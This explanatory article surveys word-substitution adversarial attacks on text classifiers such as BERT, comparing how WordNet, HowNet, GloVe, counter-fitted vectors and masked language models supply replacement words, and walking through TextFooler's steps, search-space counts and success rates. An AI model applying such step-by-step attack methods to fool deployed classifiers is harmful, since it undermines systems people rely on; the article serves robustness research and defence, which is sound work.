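# Synonym sources in word-substitution attacks on text classifiers: WordNet, GloVe, counter-fitted vectors and masked language models, and how they affect transfer and defence

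## What is a synonym-substitution attack, and where does the source of synonyms enter?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sports or business for a news story. A synonym-substitution attack makes the classifier give a wrong label by replacing some of the words with others that supposedly mean the same thing. The attack's synonym source supplies the replacement words, so it limits which altered texts the attack can produce. Some attackers use WordNet, a large lexical database of English. Others use word vectors such as GloVe, which place words that occur in similar contexts near each other, or a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the rest of the sentence.

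*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper that presents a software library for building such attacks, gives the example of a five-word film review, "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment classifier built on BERT labels the review positive, with 99% confidence. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" makes the classifier label it negative, with 100% confidence. The altered review is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. The model under attack is called the victim model.

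The example only counts because a human reader would still call the review positive. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, describe an attacker who changes "she" to "he" to fool a model that identifies gender. This attack is invalid because the swap changes the correct answer along with the prediction. Even a swap that keeps the meaning can change the correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that "wherefore" is a synonym of "why", yet swapping them could ruin an example for a classifier that tells Early Modern English from Modern English. In sentiment and news-topic classification, a swap that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label too. Attackers rely on this because their programs can't look up the true label of a newly generated text.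 Researchers can check the label afterwards by asking people. When Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Other studies have found considerably lower figures.

### The four parts of an attack

The TextAttack library builds every attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal, a source of swaps (called a "transformation" in the library), a set of constraints and a search method.

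The goal defines what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) notes that the two are equivalent when there are only two labels. The source supplies a candidate set for each word, the list of words that might replace it. Constraints are automatic filters that reject some swaps, for instance because the new word is a different part of speech or because the attack has already changed too much of the text. The search method determines which words to replace, in what order and with which candidates.

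TextFooler, the attack that turned "perfect" into "spotless", shows how the parts fit together. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for the black-box setting, where the attacker can't see inside the victim model and can only send it texts and read off the label and the confidence. It runs roughly like this:

1. Delete each word of the text in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, and leave out stop words such as "the".
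2. Take the most influential word and collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, which are word vectors adjusted after training so that synonyms lie closer together and antonyms further apart.
3. Discard neighbours with a different part of speech. Put each remaining one into the text, and discard it if a sentence encoder (a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector) rates the new text as too unlike the old one.
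4. If any surviving version gets a wrong label, output the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and go on to the next word.

The source of synonyms enters only in step 2. Changing the source to WordNet and keeping everything else the same would produce a different attack. Roth and colleagues observe that many published attacks differ from one another in just one component, so their survey sorts components rather than attacks.

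The synonym source and the constraints together determine which texts an attacker can reach. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, call this set of texts the search space. For an original text x, it contains every altered text x′ that the source can produce from x and that satisfies all the constraints. The search method only determines which of these texts the attack tries. If many of them fool the victim model, even a crude search will probably find one, but a better search won't help if none do.

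In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues found that tightening the constraints on an attack lowered its success rate by about 80 percentage points, while changing the search method made a difference of only a few points. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their earlier genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines the more promising ones and mutates the results. But TextFooler also had looser constraints. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search methods under the same constraints, with counter-fitted vectors as the source, against BERT on 1,000 short film reviews. Under TextFooler's own constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of the texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%. Under much stricter constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic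 search did better in both cases, although the original papers had suggested the opposite ranking.

### How many texts can the attacker reach?

Suppose a text has W words and the source offers T candidates for each. Yoo and colleagues give the number of possible altered texts as

(T+1)^W − 1

Each word can be replaced with one of T synonyms or left as it is, which gives T+1 options. The choices are independent, so the numbers of options multiply, and the final −1 excludes the combination in which no word changes.

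If each word in a ten-word text has T = 3 candidate substitutes, there are 4^10 − 1 = 1,048,575 possible altered texts. With T = 12 there are 13^10 − 1 = 137,858,491,848, or about 131,000 times as many. Both values of T are realistic. Zang and colleagues counted the candidates per word on three datasets. The averages were between 3.08 and 3.55 for WordNet and for a source that combines word vectors with a language-model filter. They were between 10.97 and 13.92 for HowNet, a database that describes each word by a combination of basic units of meaning.

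The formula overestimates how many texts a real attack can reach, because some words have no candidates and the constraints rule out many combinations. A cap on the number of changes has an especially large effect. Zang and colleagues discard any adversarial example with more than 25% of its words changed, which allows at most two swaps in a ten-word text. That leaves 435 altered texts with T = 3 (30 with one swap and 405 with two) and 6,600 with T = 12. The richer source now gives about 15 times as many texts, instead of 131,000 times as many. In a 200-word review, the same cap allows 50 swaps, and the gap becomes enormous again. Candidate quality aside, how much a large candidate set helps therefore depends on the length of the text and the constraints.

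### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a version that the victim model gets wrong. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack has tried to change them. If the attacker only bothers with texts that the model got right in the first place, as is usual, one figure follows from the other:

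accuracy under attack = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For example, Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack therefore had a success rate of 86.6% (74.5/86.0) on the reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly.

Both measures depend on the attack as well as the model. An attack can fail on a text even when the search space contains a version that the model would misclassify, because the search may not find it. The model's worst-case accuracy may therefore be lower than its accuracy under attack.

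How soon an unsuccessful search stops depends partly on its query budget, the number of times it may send a text to the victim model. Real services often limit or charge for queries, so an attack that needs thousands of them per text may be impractical. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet as the source, a greedy search that ranked words by deletion succeeded on 54.3% of texts, with an average of 238 queries per success. With the same source and constraints, particle swarm optimisation, in which a population of altered texts moves towards the best versions found so far, reached 74.9% but needed 28,971 queries. A fair test of two sources therefore has to use the same search method, query budget and constraints for both.

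Six datasets recur in this research. The lengths below are averages from Jin and colleagues, except for SST-2, where the figure is from Zang and colleagues:

- IMDB: long film reviews, positive or negative, 215 words.
- MR: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, 20 words.
- SST-2: also single sentences from film reviews with the same two labels, 17 words.
- Yelp: customer reviews, where one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive, 152 words.
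- AG News: the title and description of a news article, with four topics (world, sports, business, science and technology), 43 words.
- SNLI: pairs of sentences, where the model judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Attackers usually change only the second sentence, which has about 8 words.

Text length strongly affects how easy a dataset is to attack. Alzantot and colleagues succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews but on 70% of SNLI pairs. They attributed the difference to SNLI's short sentences, although the victim models also differed.

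### The main attacks and their sources

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues and TextFooler take their candidates from counter-fitted vectors. PWWS, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses WordNet and also swaps names of people or places for other names of the same kind. TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) looks up a word's five nearest neighbours in GloVe, but this is only one of five kinds of edit it tries on each word. The other four are misspellings or stray spaces, so TextBugger's success rate is weak evidence about GloVe alone.

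Several papers from 2020 began using masked language models as a source of replacement words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT to generate replacements against classifiers also built on BERT. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) did something similar. CLARE, the attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), can also insert a new word or merge two neighbouring words into one, so it is not purely a substitution attack.

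| Attack | Year | Synonym source | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack (Alzantot) | 2018 | Counter-fitted vectors | Genetic algorithm |
| TextBugger | 2018 | GloVe | Greedy, most important words first |
| PWWS | 2019 | WordNet | Greedy, most important words first |
| TextFooler | 2019 | Counter-fitted vectors | Greedy, most important words first |
| Particle-swarm attack (Zang) | 2019 | HowNet | Particle swarm optimisation |
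| BERT-Attack | 2020 | Masked language model | Greedy, most important words first |
| BAE | 2020 | Masked language model | Greedy, most important words first |
| CLARE | 2020 | Masked language model | Repeated single edits |

The older sources remain in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a new genetic attack that takes its replacements from GloVe.

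The published success rates of these attacks don't isolate the effect of the synonym source, because the attacks differ in other ways too. PWWS and TextFooler, for instance, use different sources and broadly similar greedy searches, but their constraints differ. The version of PWWS in the TextAttack library is constrained only to leave stop words alone and never change the same word twice, while TextFooler adds the part-of-speech and similarity filters described above. If PWWS succeeds more often on some dataset, the reason could be WordNet or the missing filters.

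### Two meanings of "transfer"

An attacker who has no access to the model they want to fool can make adversarial examples against another model and hope that the same altered texts also fool the target. This is transfer across models, which is what most papers in the field mean by "transferability".

A defender faces a different problem, in which the model stays the same and the source of the attack changes. For example, a defender might harden a model with swaps from WordNet and then face an attacker who uses candidates from HowNet or BERT. Protection across sources is the extent to which the defence still works after such a change.

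Zang and colleagues tested both on SST-2, using the same WordNet attack each time, with a greedy search. For transfer across models, they made adversarial examples against a BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and gave them to BERT. BERT classified 64.94% of them correctly, so about 35% of the examples fooled it as well. (A few of these would have been errors anyway, since BERT gets about 10% of the unaltered test sentences wrong.)

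Adversarial training is a defence that adds adversarial examples to a classifier's training data and retrains it. In one experiment, it gave a BiLSTM slight protection against the attack that supplied the examples and almost none against two attacks using other synonym sources. The BiLSTM was retrained with 692 adversarial examples from the WordNet attack, whose success rate then fell by 3.50 percentage points from 73.30%. The success rate of an attack based on word vectors fell by 0.60 points, and that of the HowNet attack rose by 0.03 points.

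## How does each source produce its candidate words?

WordNet, HowNet and word vectors give a word the same candidates wherever it appears. A masked language model also uses the rest of the sentence, so it can propose different replacements for "poor" in "the service was poor" and "the family was poor". People compiled WordNet and HowNet by hand, while GloVe vectors and BERT come from training on large amounts of text. Counter-fitted vectors combine the two approaches.

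### WordNet: a set of synonyms for each sense

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, one set for each meaning, so a word with several meanings appears in several sets. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of the verb "recommend", which belongs to {recommend, commend} in the sense "express a good opinion of" and to {recommend, urge, advocate} in the sense "push for something".

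An attack such as PWWS ignores these divisions and takes the union of all the sets that contain the word:

candidates(w) = (S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ) without w itself

For "recommend" this gives "commend", "urge" and "advocate". If a film review ends with "I highly recommend it", only "commend" keeps the meaning.

The attacker could work out which sense of the word the review uses and take synonyms only from the matching set. Some programs identify word senses, and Chiang and Lee use one in their analysis. But these programs make mistakes, and keeping to one sense leaves fewer words to try, so an attacker who mainly wants a high success rate has little reason to use them.

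WordNet can supply synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Chiang and Lee reproduce PWWS's version of a news story about a company that won a grant to study peptides. The attack replaced "study" with "bailiwick", a synonym of "study" in the sense of a field of knowledge. It also replaced the article "A" with "amp", because WordNet lists "A" as an abbreviation of "ampere". The filter that protects stop words apparently missed "A" because it was capitalised. In another story, "blood" in a sentence about a blood test became "lineage".

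WordNet's other weakness is coverage. Zang and colleagues point out that it has no synonyms for many words, including most names, and few for the rest. PWWS handles names by swapping one for another of the same kind, but a different person's name is not a synonym. WordNet's list of candidates is also fixed, because a word either shares a synonym set with "recommend" or doesn't. In a vector space, an attacker who wants more candidates can accept words that are further away.

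### HowNet: words with the same units of meaning

HowNet describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with a fixed set of about 2,000 sememes, which are supposed to be the smallest units of meaning. Like WordNet, it treats each sense of a word separately. Zang and colleagues use HowNet to let one word replace another if some sense of the first has exactly the same sememes as some sense of the second. For example, if HowNet described a sense of "pie" with the single sememe "food", every other word with a sense described only by "food" would become a candidate.

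Zang and colleagues replace only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and require the new word to be the same part of speech. They reduce each word to its dictionary form before looking it up and restore the ending afterwards, so a plural noun gets a plural replacement. Because they accept a match on any sense of a word, their attack ignores context as much as one that pools WordNet's synonym sets.

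They argue that words with the same sememes should have the same meaning, but the sememe descriptions are often too coarse to ensure this. Their candidates for "pie" include "ham", "popcorn" and "chocolate". With 2,000 sememes to describe 100,000 words, many words with different meanings will share a description. This matters less in sentiment classification, since changing "pie" to "ham" in a positive review leaves it positive. It would matter more with the sentence pairs of SNLI, because "she ate a pie" does not imply "she ate popcorn".

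### GloVe: words that appear in similar company

GloVe, which researchers at Stanford released in 2014, learns one vector for each word from counts of which words appear near each other. Let X_ij be the number of times word j occurs within a few words of word i in the training text. A program goes through the text once to collect these counts, then chooses the vectors that minimise

J = Σ f(X_ij) · (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

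The sum runs over all pairs of words in the vocabulary. The vector for word i is w_i, and w̃_j is a second vector, for word j as a neighbour. The numbers b_i and b̃_j adjust for some words being more common than others. The weight f is zero for pairs that never occur together, rises with the count, and stays at 1 from a count of 100 upwards, so that very frequent pairs don't dominate. The dot product of two words' vectors should match the logarithm of how often the words occur together.

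Stanford's NLP group explains the idea behind GloVe using ratios of word co-occurrence counts. "Solid" appears near "ice" much more often than near "steam", "gas" does the opposite, and "water" often appears near both. The ratios therefore carry some information about what "ice" and "steam" mean.

To find candidates, an attack compares the target word's vector with every other vector in the vocabulary. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

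cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine between two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attack keeps the k words whose vectors have the highest cosines with the original word's vector.

Antonyms also appear near similar words. Reviewers write "the food was good" and "the food was bad", and both adjectives turn up near "very", "service" and "acting". Suppose "bad" occurred exactly half as often as "good" near every other word. Then log X_bad,j would equal log X_good,j − log 2 for every j. If a vector w and number b fitted the counts for "good" perfectly, w and b − log 2 would fit the counts for "bad" perfectly, so the objective would not push the two words' vectors apart. Real counts are less regular ("good" often comes before "morning", and "bad" rarely does), so the vectors differ, but they stay close.

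*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the nearest GloVe neighbours of a few words. The five closest to "east" are "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". The neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". An attack that uses raw GloVe neighbours could therefore turn a complaint about an expensive restaurant into praise for an inexpensive one. If the classifier then changed its label from negative to positive, the attack would count as a success even though the classifier was right.

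Stanford NLP has published GloVe vectors trained in 2024, but newer text doesn't solve the antonym problem because antonyms still appear in similar contexts. Singh and colleagues chose GloVe for their 2026 attack to make the altered texts more similar in meaning to the originals. An attack with that aim needs another way to exclude antonyms.

### Counter-fitting: pushing antonyms apart

Mrkšić and colleagues wanted a restaurant-search dialogue system to treat "pricey", but not "cheap", as a synonym for "expensive". Their method takes existing word vectors and lists of synonym and antonym pairs, then adjusts the vectors so that synonyms move closer together and antonyms move further apart. It measures the distance between two words as d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v), which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

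The adjusted vectors u′ and v′ should make three costs as small as possible:

- Antonym repel (AR) adds max(0, 1 − d(u′, v′)) for each antonym pair. A pair stops costing anything once its vectors are at right angles.
- Synonym attract (SA) adds d(u′, v′) for each synonym pair, so it keeps pulling until the two vectors point the same way.
- Vector space preservation (VSP) adds max(0, d(u′, v′) − d(u, v)) for words that were close neighbours to begin with, within a distance of 0.2. It penalises old neighbours for drifting apart. They can move closer together for free.

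The total loss is k₁AR + k₂SA + k₃VSP, and Mrkšić and colleagues weight the three terms equally. They reduce the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each vector slightly in the direction that lowers it. Twenty passes take less than two minutes on a laptop.

One update on made-up vectors shows the three terms at work. Take four words with vectors of length 1:

- expensive = (1, 0)
- inexpensive = (0.6, 0.8)
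- costly = (0.6, −0.8)
- lavish = (0.96, 0.28)

The antonym list pairs "expensive" with "inexpensive", and the synonym list pairs it with "costly". "Lavish" is on neither list but starts as a close neighbour of "expensive". At first, "expensive" is at a distance of 0.40 from both "inexpensive" and "costly". The antonym pair adds 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 to the loss, and the synonym pair adds 0.40. The preservation term is zero because no vectors have moved yet, so the total loss is 1.00.

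To keep the arithmetic short, let only "expensive" move. With e for its vector and x for another word's, both of length 1, the gradient of d(e, x) with respect to e is −(x − (e · x)e). This comes to (0, −0.8) for "inexpensive" and (0, 0.8) for "costly". The antonym cost falls as distance grows, which reverses the sign of the first gradient, so both terms contribute (0, 0.8) and the sum is (0, 1.6). A step of size 0.1 against this gradient gives

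(1, 0) − 0.1 × (0, 1.6) = (1, −0.16)

| Distance from "expensive" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| inexpensive | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| costly | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| lavish | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The synonym is now much closer than the antonym, but "expensive" has also moved away from "lavish" by 0.056. The preservation term includes this change twice, once for each word, which adds 0.11 and makes the total loss 0.47 + 0.28 + 0.11 = 0.86. At the next step, the preservation term will pull "expensive" slightly back towards "lavish", which limits how much the two lists can distort the rest of the space.

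Counter-fitting GloVe vectors removes "cheaper" and "inexpensive" from the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". The new five are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". This is a clear improvement, although "afford" is a verb with a different meaning. The neighbours of "British" were headed by "American" and "Australian". After counter-fitting they include "London" and "BBC", which have more to do with Britain but can't replace "British" in a sentence.

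### Where the word pairs came from

Mrkšić and colleagues took synonym pairs only from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB). They took antonym pairs from both PPDB and WordNet, counting two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposites. This gave them 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of the 76,427 most frequent words in a collection of film and television subtitles.

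WordNet's antonyms still had a large effect. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. A score of 1 would mean that the vectors ranked the pairs exactly as people did. GloVe scored 0.41. Adding only PPDB synonyms raised this to 0.46, adding only WordNet antonyms raised it to 0.52, and adding all the lists together raised it to 0.58.

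An attack with counter-fitted vectors therefore proposes words fairly independently of WordNet, but it relies more on WordNet to exclude words. Chiang and Lee found no WordNet antonyms in the counter-fitted candidate lists they examined, but this check was not independent of the vectors, because counter-fitting had already used WordNet's antonyms to push such words apart.

PPDB's makers built it automatically from texts and their translations, treating two English words as probable paraphrases if they often correspond to the same foreign word. This method takes little effort and covers many words, but it also pairs words that match different meanings of the foreign word. This probably explains some of the odder candidates further down.

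### GloVe or Paragram?

Papers disagree about which vectors attackers have counter-fitted. Alzantot and colleagues write that they applied the method to GloVe vectors, and Chiang and Lee also say that TextFooler's candidates come from counter-fitted GloVe. But Mrkšić and colleagues applied their method to both GloVe and Paragram-SL999 vectors, and the counter-fitted Paragram vectors scored higher on SimLex-999 (0.74, against 0.58 for counter-fitted GloVe).

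Mrkšić and colleagues distribute the Paragram version. In his notes on the published code, Mrkšić writes that it scores 0.74 on SimLex-999 and that anyone can reproduce it by counter-fitting Paragram vectors. TextFooler very probably uses this version, because Jin and colleagues chose their vectors for having the best results on SimLex-999, which the GloVe version never had.

The TextAttack library's code partly confirms this. A comment in its version of TextFooler correctly identifies the vectors as counter-fitted Paragram-SL999. The function that loads them has "counterfitted_GLOVE" in its name, but the file it opens is called "paragram.npy". The settings that Morris and colleagues print for the library's version of the genetic attack refer to the same Paragram file. So whatever Alzantot and colleagues originally used, later experiments that run their attack through TextAttack use Paragram.

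Calling the vectors "GloVe" is still partly right, because Paragram itself starts from GloVe. *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back* (2015) takes 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion words and other tokens of web text, and trains them further on 169,591 word pairs from PPDB. This moves the two words of a pair closer to each other than to words from other pairs. Counter-fitting then adjusts the Paragram vectors, using PPDB again. That would explain why WordNet antonyms alone raised Paragram's score on SimLex-999 from 0.69 to 0.74, while adding PPDB synonyms and antonyms brought no further gain.

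The SimLex-999 scores probably overstate Paragram's quality somewhat, because its makers chose the training settings that scored highest on that test (hence the "SL999" in its name). In the dialogue experiments of Mrkšić and colleagues, counter-fitted Paragram had no clear advantage over counter-fitted GloVe.

Attacks that use the same vector file still get different candidate sets. Alzantot and colleagues take the 8 nearest neighbours by straight-line distance, have a language model rank them by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keep the best 4. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, takes up to 50 neighbours by cosine similarity. They give a minimum similarity of 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found that the released code uses 0.5.

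Other programs also use 0.5 as a threshold, but for different measures. TextAttack's genetic attack allows a squared distance of up to 0.5. OpenAttack, another library for attacking text classifiers, has a default limit of 0.5 on the distance itself. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 × (1 − cosine), so these limits correspond to minimum cosines of 0.75 and 0.875, both much stricter than TextFooler's minimum of 0.5.

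All static vectors, counter-fitted or not, are limited because they represent all of a word's senses with a single vector. WordNet keeps the two senses of "recommend" separate, even if attackers then mix them.

### Masked language models: is the original word visible?

BERT is trained to fill in gaps in text. The training procedure selects 15% of the words (or parts of words) in a text, replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with random words, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT has to predict the original word in every case. The trained model can then give each word in its vocabulary a probability of appearing at a given place in a sentence, and an attack takes the K most probable words as its candidates.

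A masked language model uses the whole sentence to predict a word, so its candidates often match the relevant sense. In *BAE*'s example, "The restaurant service was poor", a static source might replace "poor" with "broke", while a masked model can produce "terrible". But a word that fits the sentence can still mean the opposite of the one it replaces. *BAE* notes that BERT may well replace "good" with "bad" in "the food was good".

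An attacker using a masked language model can hide the original word from the model or leave it in place. BAE replaces the word with the mask symbol, takes BERT's 50 most probable words for that position, and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity, as TextFooler does. BERT therefore has to predict the candidates from the context alone. In a long review, the surrounding sentences may show that the writer liked the food, but if the whole text is "The food was good", the other three words don't show it.

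BERT-Attack leaves the original word unmasked when it generates candidates. Li and colleagues explain why with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" were masked, "dog" would fit just as well, but leaving it in the input shifts BERT's predictions for that position towards "cat" and words the model treats as similar. BERT can handle such input because it was also trained to predict some words that were left visible.

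Chiang and Lee mistakenly attribute masking to BERT-Attack and keeping the word visible to BAE. Their measurements of the two procedures are still valid, but the masking results apply to BAE's source and the visible-word results to BERT-Attack's. The mix-up is understandable because BERT-Attack does use the mask symbol when finding which words matter most to the victim model. It masks each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label falls.

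Leaving the words visible also saves time, because BERT-Attack can run BERT once to get candidates for every position in the text, while BAE has to run it again for each word it tries to replace. But BAE masks the text as it stands after earlier swaps, so its later candidates can reflect those swaps. BERT-Attack's candidates all come from the original sentence, so two replacements that each fit the original may not fit together.

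BERT splits rare words into pieces, and a prediction for a single piece isn't a word. If a word consists of t pieces, BERT-Attack combines the top K predictions for each piece, which gives K^t combinations. With K = 48, the value Chiang and Lee list for the attack, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592. The attack uses BERT to rate how plausible each combination is and keeps the best K.

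A masked model can't guarantee that a candidate has the same meaning as the original word. Leaving the original word visible helps somewhat, but Li and colleagues concede that BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. For sentiment classification, they therefore remove antonyms with a dictionary, citing Mrkšić and colleagues. So an attack that supposedly gets its words from BERT alone also relies on the same kind of word list as counter-fitting.

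### How independent are the sources?

Researchers often treat an attack with a different source as an independent test of a model. The sources have more in common than their names suggest:

| Source | What it is made from |
|---|---|
| WordNet | Synonym and antonym sets compiled by people |
| HowNet | Sememe labels assigned by people |
| GloVe | Counts of neighbouring words in web text |
| Counter-fitted Paragram vectors | GloVe, PPDB word pairs and WordNet antonyms |
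| BERT | Prediction of missing words in text |

WordNet and HowNet are the most clearly separate pair. GloVe and the counter-fitted vectors are the most closely related, since the counter-fitted vectors derive from GloVe. BERT is not directly connected to GloVe, but both have trouble with antonyms because both learn from the contexts words appear in.

A source can also be related to the victim model. Alzantot and colleagues stress that the attacker's vectors are independent of those inside the victim models. The two sets are separate copies, but both derive from GloVe. BAE and BERT-Attack often use BERT to attack classifiers that started out as the same BERT. This doesn't necessarily help the attacker. TextFooler sometimes did better than BAE's word replacements against BERT classifiers, and *BAE* suggests that words BERT itself considers likely may not disturb such a classifier much.

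### The same words in different sources

Zang and colleagues list candidates for "pie" in a sentence from a film review, where a woman "breaks the pie dish". Chiang and Lee do the same for "team" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The table shows a selection from their lists, plus WordNet's entry for "team" for comparison. A dash means that neither paper covers the combination.

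| Source | "pie" | "team" |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | none | squad |
| HowNet | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, cake, pizza, chocolate (63 in all) | – |
| Counter-fitted vectors | tart, pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake | squad, group, panel, equipment, computer, appliance, chore, remit, grupo |
| BERT, word hidden | – | fund, sponsor, investor, company, rocket, helicopter, planet, google |
| BERT, word visible | – | crew, club, committee, firm, partnership, nation, boat, weekend |

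The vector-based list for "pie" is short because Zang and colleagues use the genetic attack's version of the source, which filters candidates with a language model. "Tart" is a reasonable replacement, and "apple" presumably comes from "apple pie". "Shoemaker" can be explained by "cobbler", which means both a fruit dessert and a person who mends shoes. If "cobbler" has only one vector, it will lie near both "pie" and "shoemaker" and can bring the two closer together.

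The candidates for "team" may have a similar explanation. They include "equipment", "computer" and "appliance", which English text alone seems unlikely to place near "team". But PPDB pairs English words that share a translation, and the Spanish word "equipo" can mean a team, equipment or a computer. The candidates also include a Spanish word, "grupo". Similarly, the list for "sets" contains "gambling", "toys" and "game", as well as the French word "jeu", which can mean a set or a game.

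BERT makes a different kind of mistake. When "team" is hidden, most of its candidates make a sensible headline, but few of them mean "team". A private "fund", "sponsor" or "company", for example, could well set a launch date for a spaceflight. When the word is visible, BERT proposes more words for groups, such as "crew", "club" and "committee", but also "weekend" and "boat".

WordNet's three candidates for "recommend" all have to do with speaking in favour of something. A masked model isn't limited to related meanings, and "doubt" would fit just as well as "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". When BERT-Attack changed a favourable film review that ended with this sentence, it kept "recommend" and replaced "highly" with "inordinately". A human reader would still take the review as positive, but the classifier's label changed to negative.

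TextFooler replaces "Private Team" in the spaceflight headline with "Privy Remit", taking both words from the counter-fitted vectors. The candidates for "private" also include "secretive" and "soldier", which comes from the military rank. "Remit" can be a noun, like "team", so it can pass a part-of-speech check.

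## How many of the candidates are real synonyms, and do the filters remove the rest?

Swaps as bad as "Privy Remit" are common in these attacks. Chiang and Lee sorted the replacement words of several attacks into five types, with WordNet as the standard:

- Right-sense synonyms share a synonym set with the original word in the sense that the text uses.
- Wrong-sense synonyms share a set with it only in some other sense.
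- Word forms are variants of the original word, such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend".
- Antonyms are words that WordNet lists as opposites.
- "Others" are all the remaining words.

They count only right-sense synonyms as valid. Word forms keep most of the meaning, but usually make the sentence ungrammatical.

### Counting synonyms

Chiang and Lee first examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG News, which replaced 26,600 words in total. Of these replacements, 20.2% were right-sense synonyms, 75.4% were wrong-sense synonyms and about 3.8% were word forms. An appendix to the paper gives slightly different figures for the same replacements, with 16.2% right-sense, 73.2% wrong-sense and 6.7% "others". By either count, about 80% or more of the replacements were not right-sense synonyms.

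These shares depend on the program that decided which sense of a word each story used. When it picks the wrong sense, a good swap can count as bad, or a bad one as good. The human ratings further down don't depend on this program, so they are a useful check.

For the other sources, Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News stories and generated 30 candidates for each. The average list contained:

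| Source | Right sense | Wrong sense | Word forms | Antonyms | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

The counter-fitted vectors supplied one synonym with the right sense for every four or five words attacked. BERT supplied one for every seven words when its input included the original word, and one for about every twelve when it didn't.

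These numbers make the sources look worse than they are, because WordNet has few synonyms per word. Counts by Zang and colleagues on three other datasets put the figure at about three across all senses. If the AG News words are similar, a list of 30 that included every WordNet synonym would still contain about 27 "others". The counter-fitted vectors gave 1.23 synonyms of either kind, which may be about two fifths of what WordNet has. But an attack that works through the whole list still tries far more non-synonyms than synonyms.

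### Is WordNet a fair standard?

WordNet leaves out many near-synonyms, which all count as "others". Chiang and Lee acknowledge that they didn't ask people to rate this group. They argue that a valid replacement should at least be a synonym in WordNet, and that readers can judge the "others" from the lists they print.

Their own example suggests that this requirement is too strict. WordNet's only synonym for "team" is "squad", so "group" and "crew" count as "others". Yet "Second Private Group Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight" is a good headline. For "sets", BERT's candidates include "announces" and "names" when the word is visible. Both work before "launch date", although neither is a general synonym of "set". A thesaurus can't list every word that fits a particular sentence, so the WordNet standard probably undercounts BERT's valid substitutes the most.

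Still, correcting for this wouldn't change the result much. Among the 30 counter-fitted candidates for "team", "group" is the only clear synonym to add to "squad". Most of the rest are words for machines, tasks or panels. With "private" hidden, BERT's candidates include "google", "ukrainian", "baltimore" and "donald". If one or two of the 27 "others" in a typical counter-fitted list were usable, the share of good candidates would rise from under 1% to between 4% and 7%. That is a rough guess from a single headline, but the true share would have to be many times higher before most candidates were valid.

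### What the filters let through

A bad candidate does no harm if a filter removes it. Chiang and Lee tested three common filters: word-vector similarity, sentence-vector similarity, and a grammar checker.

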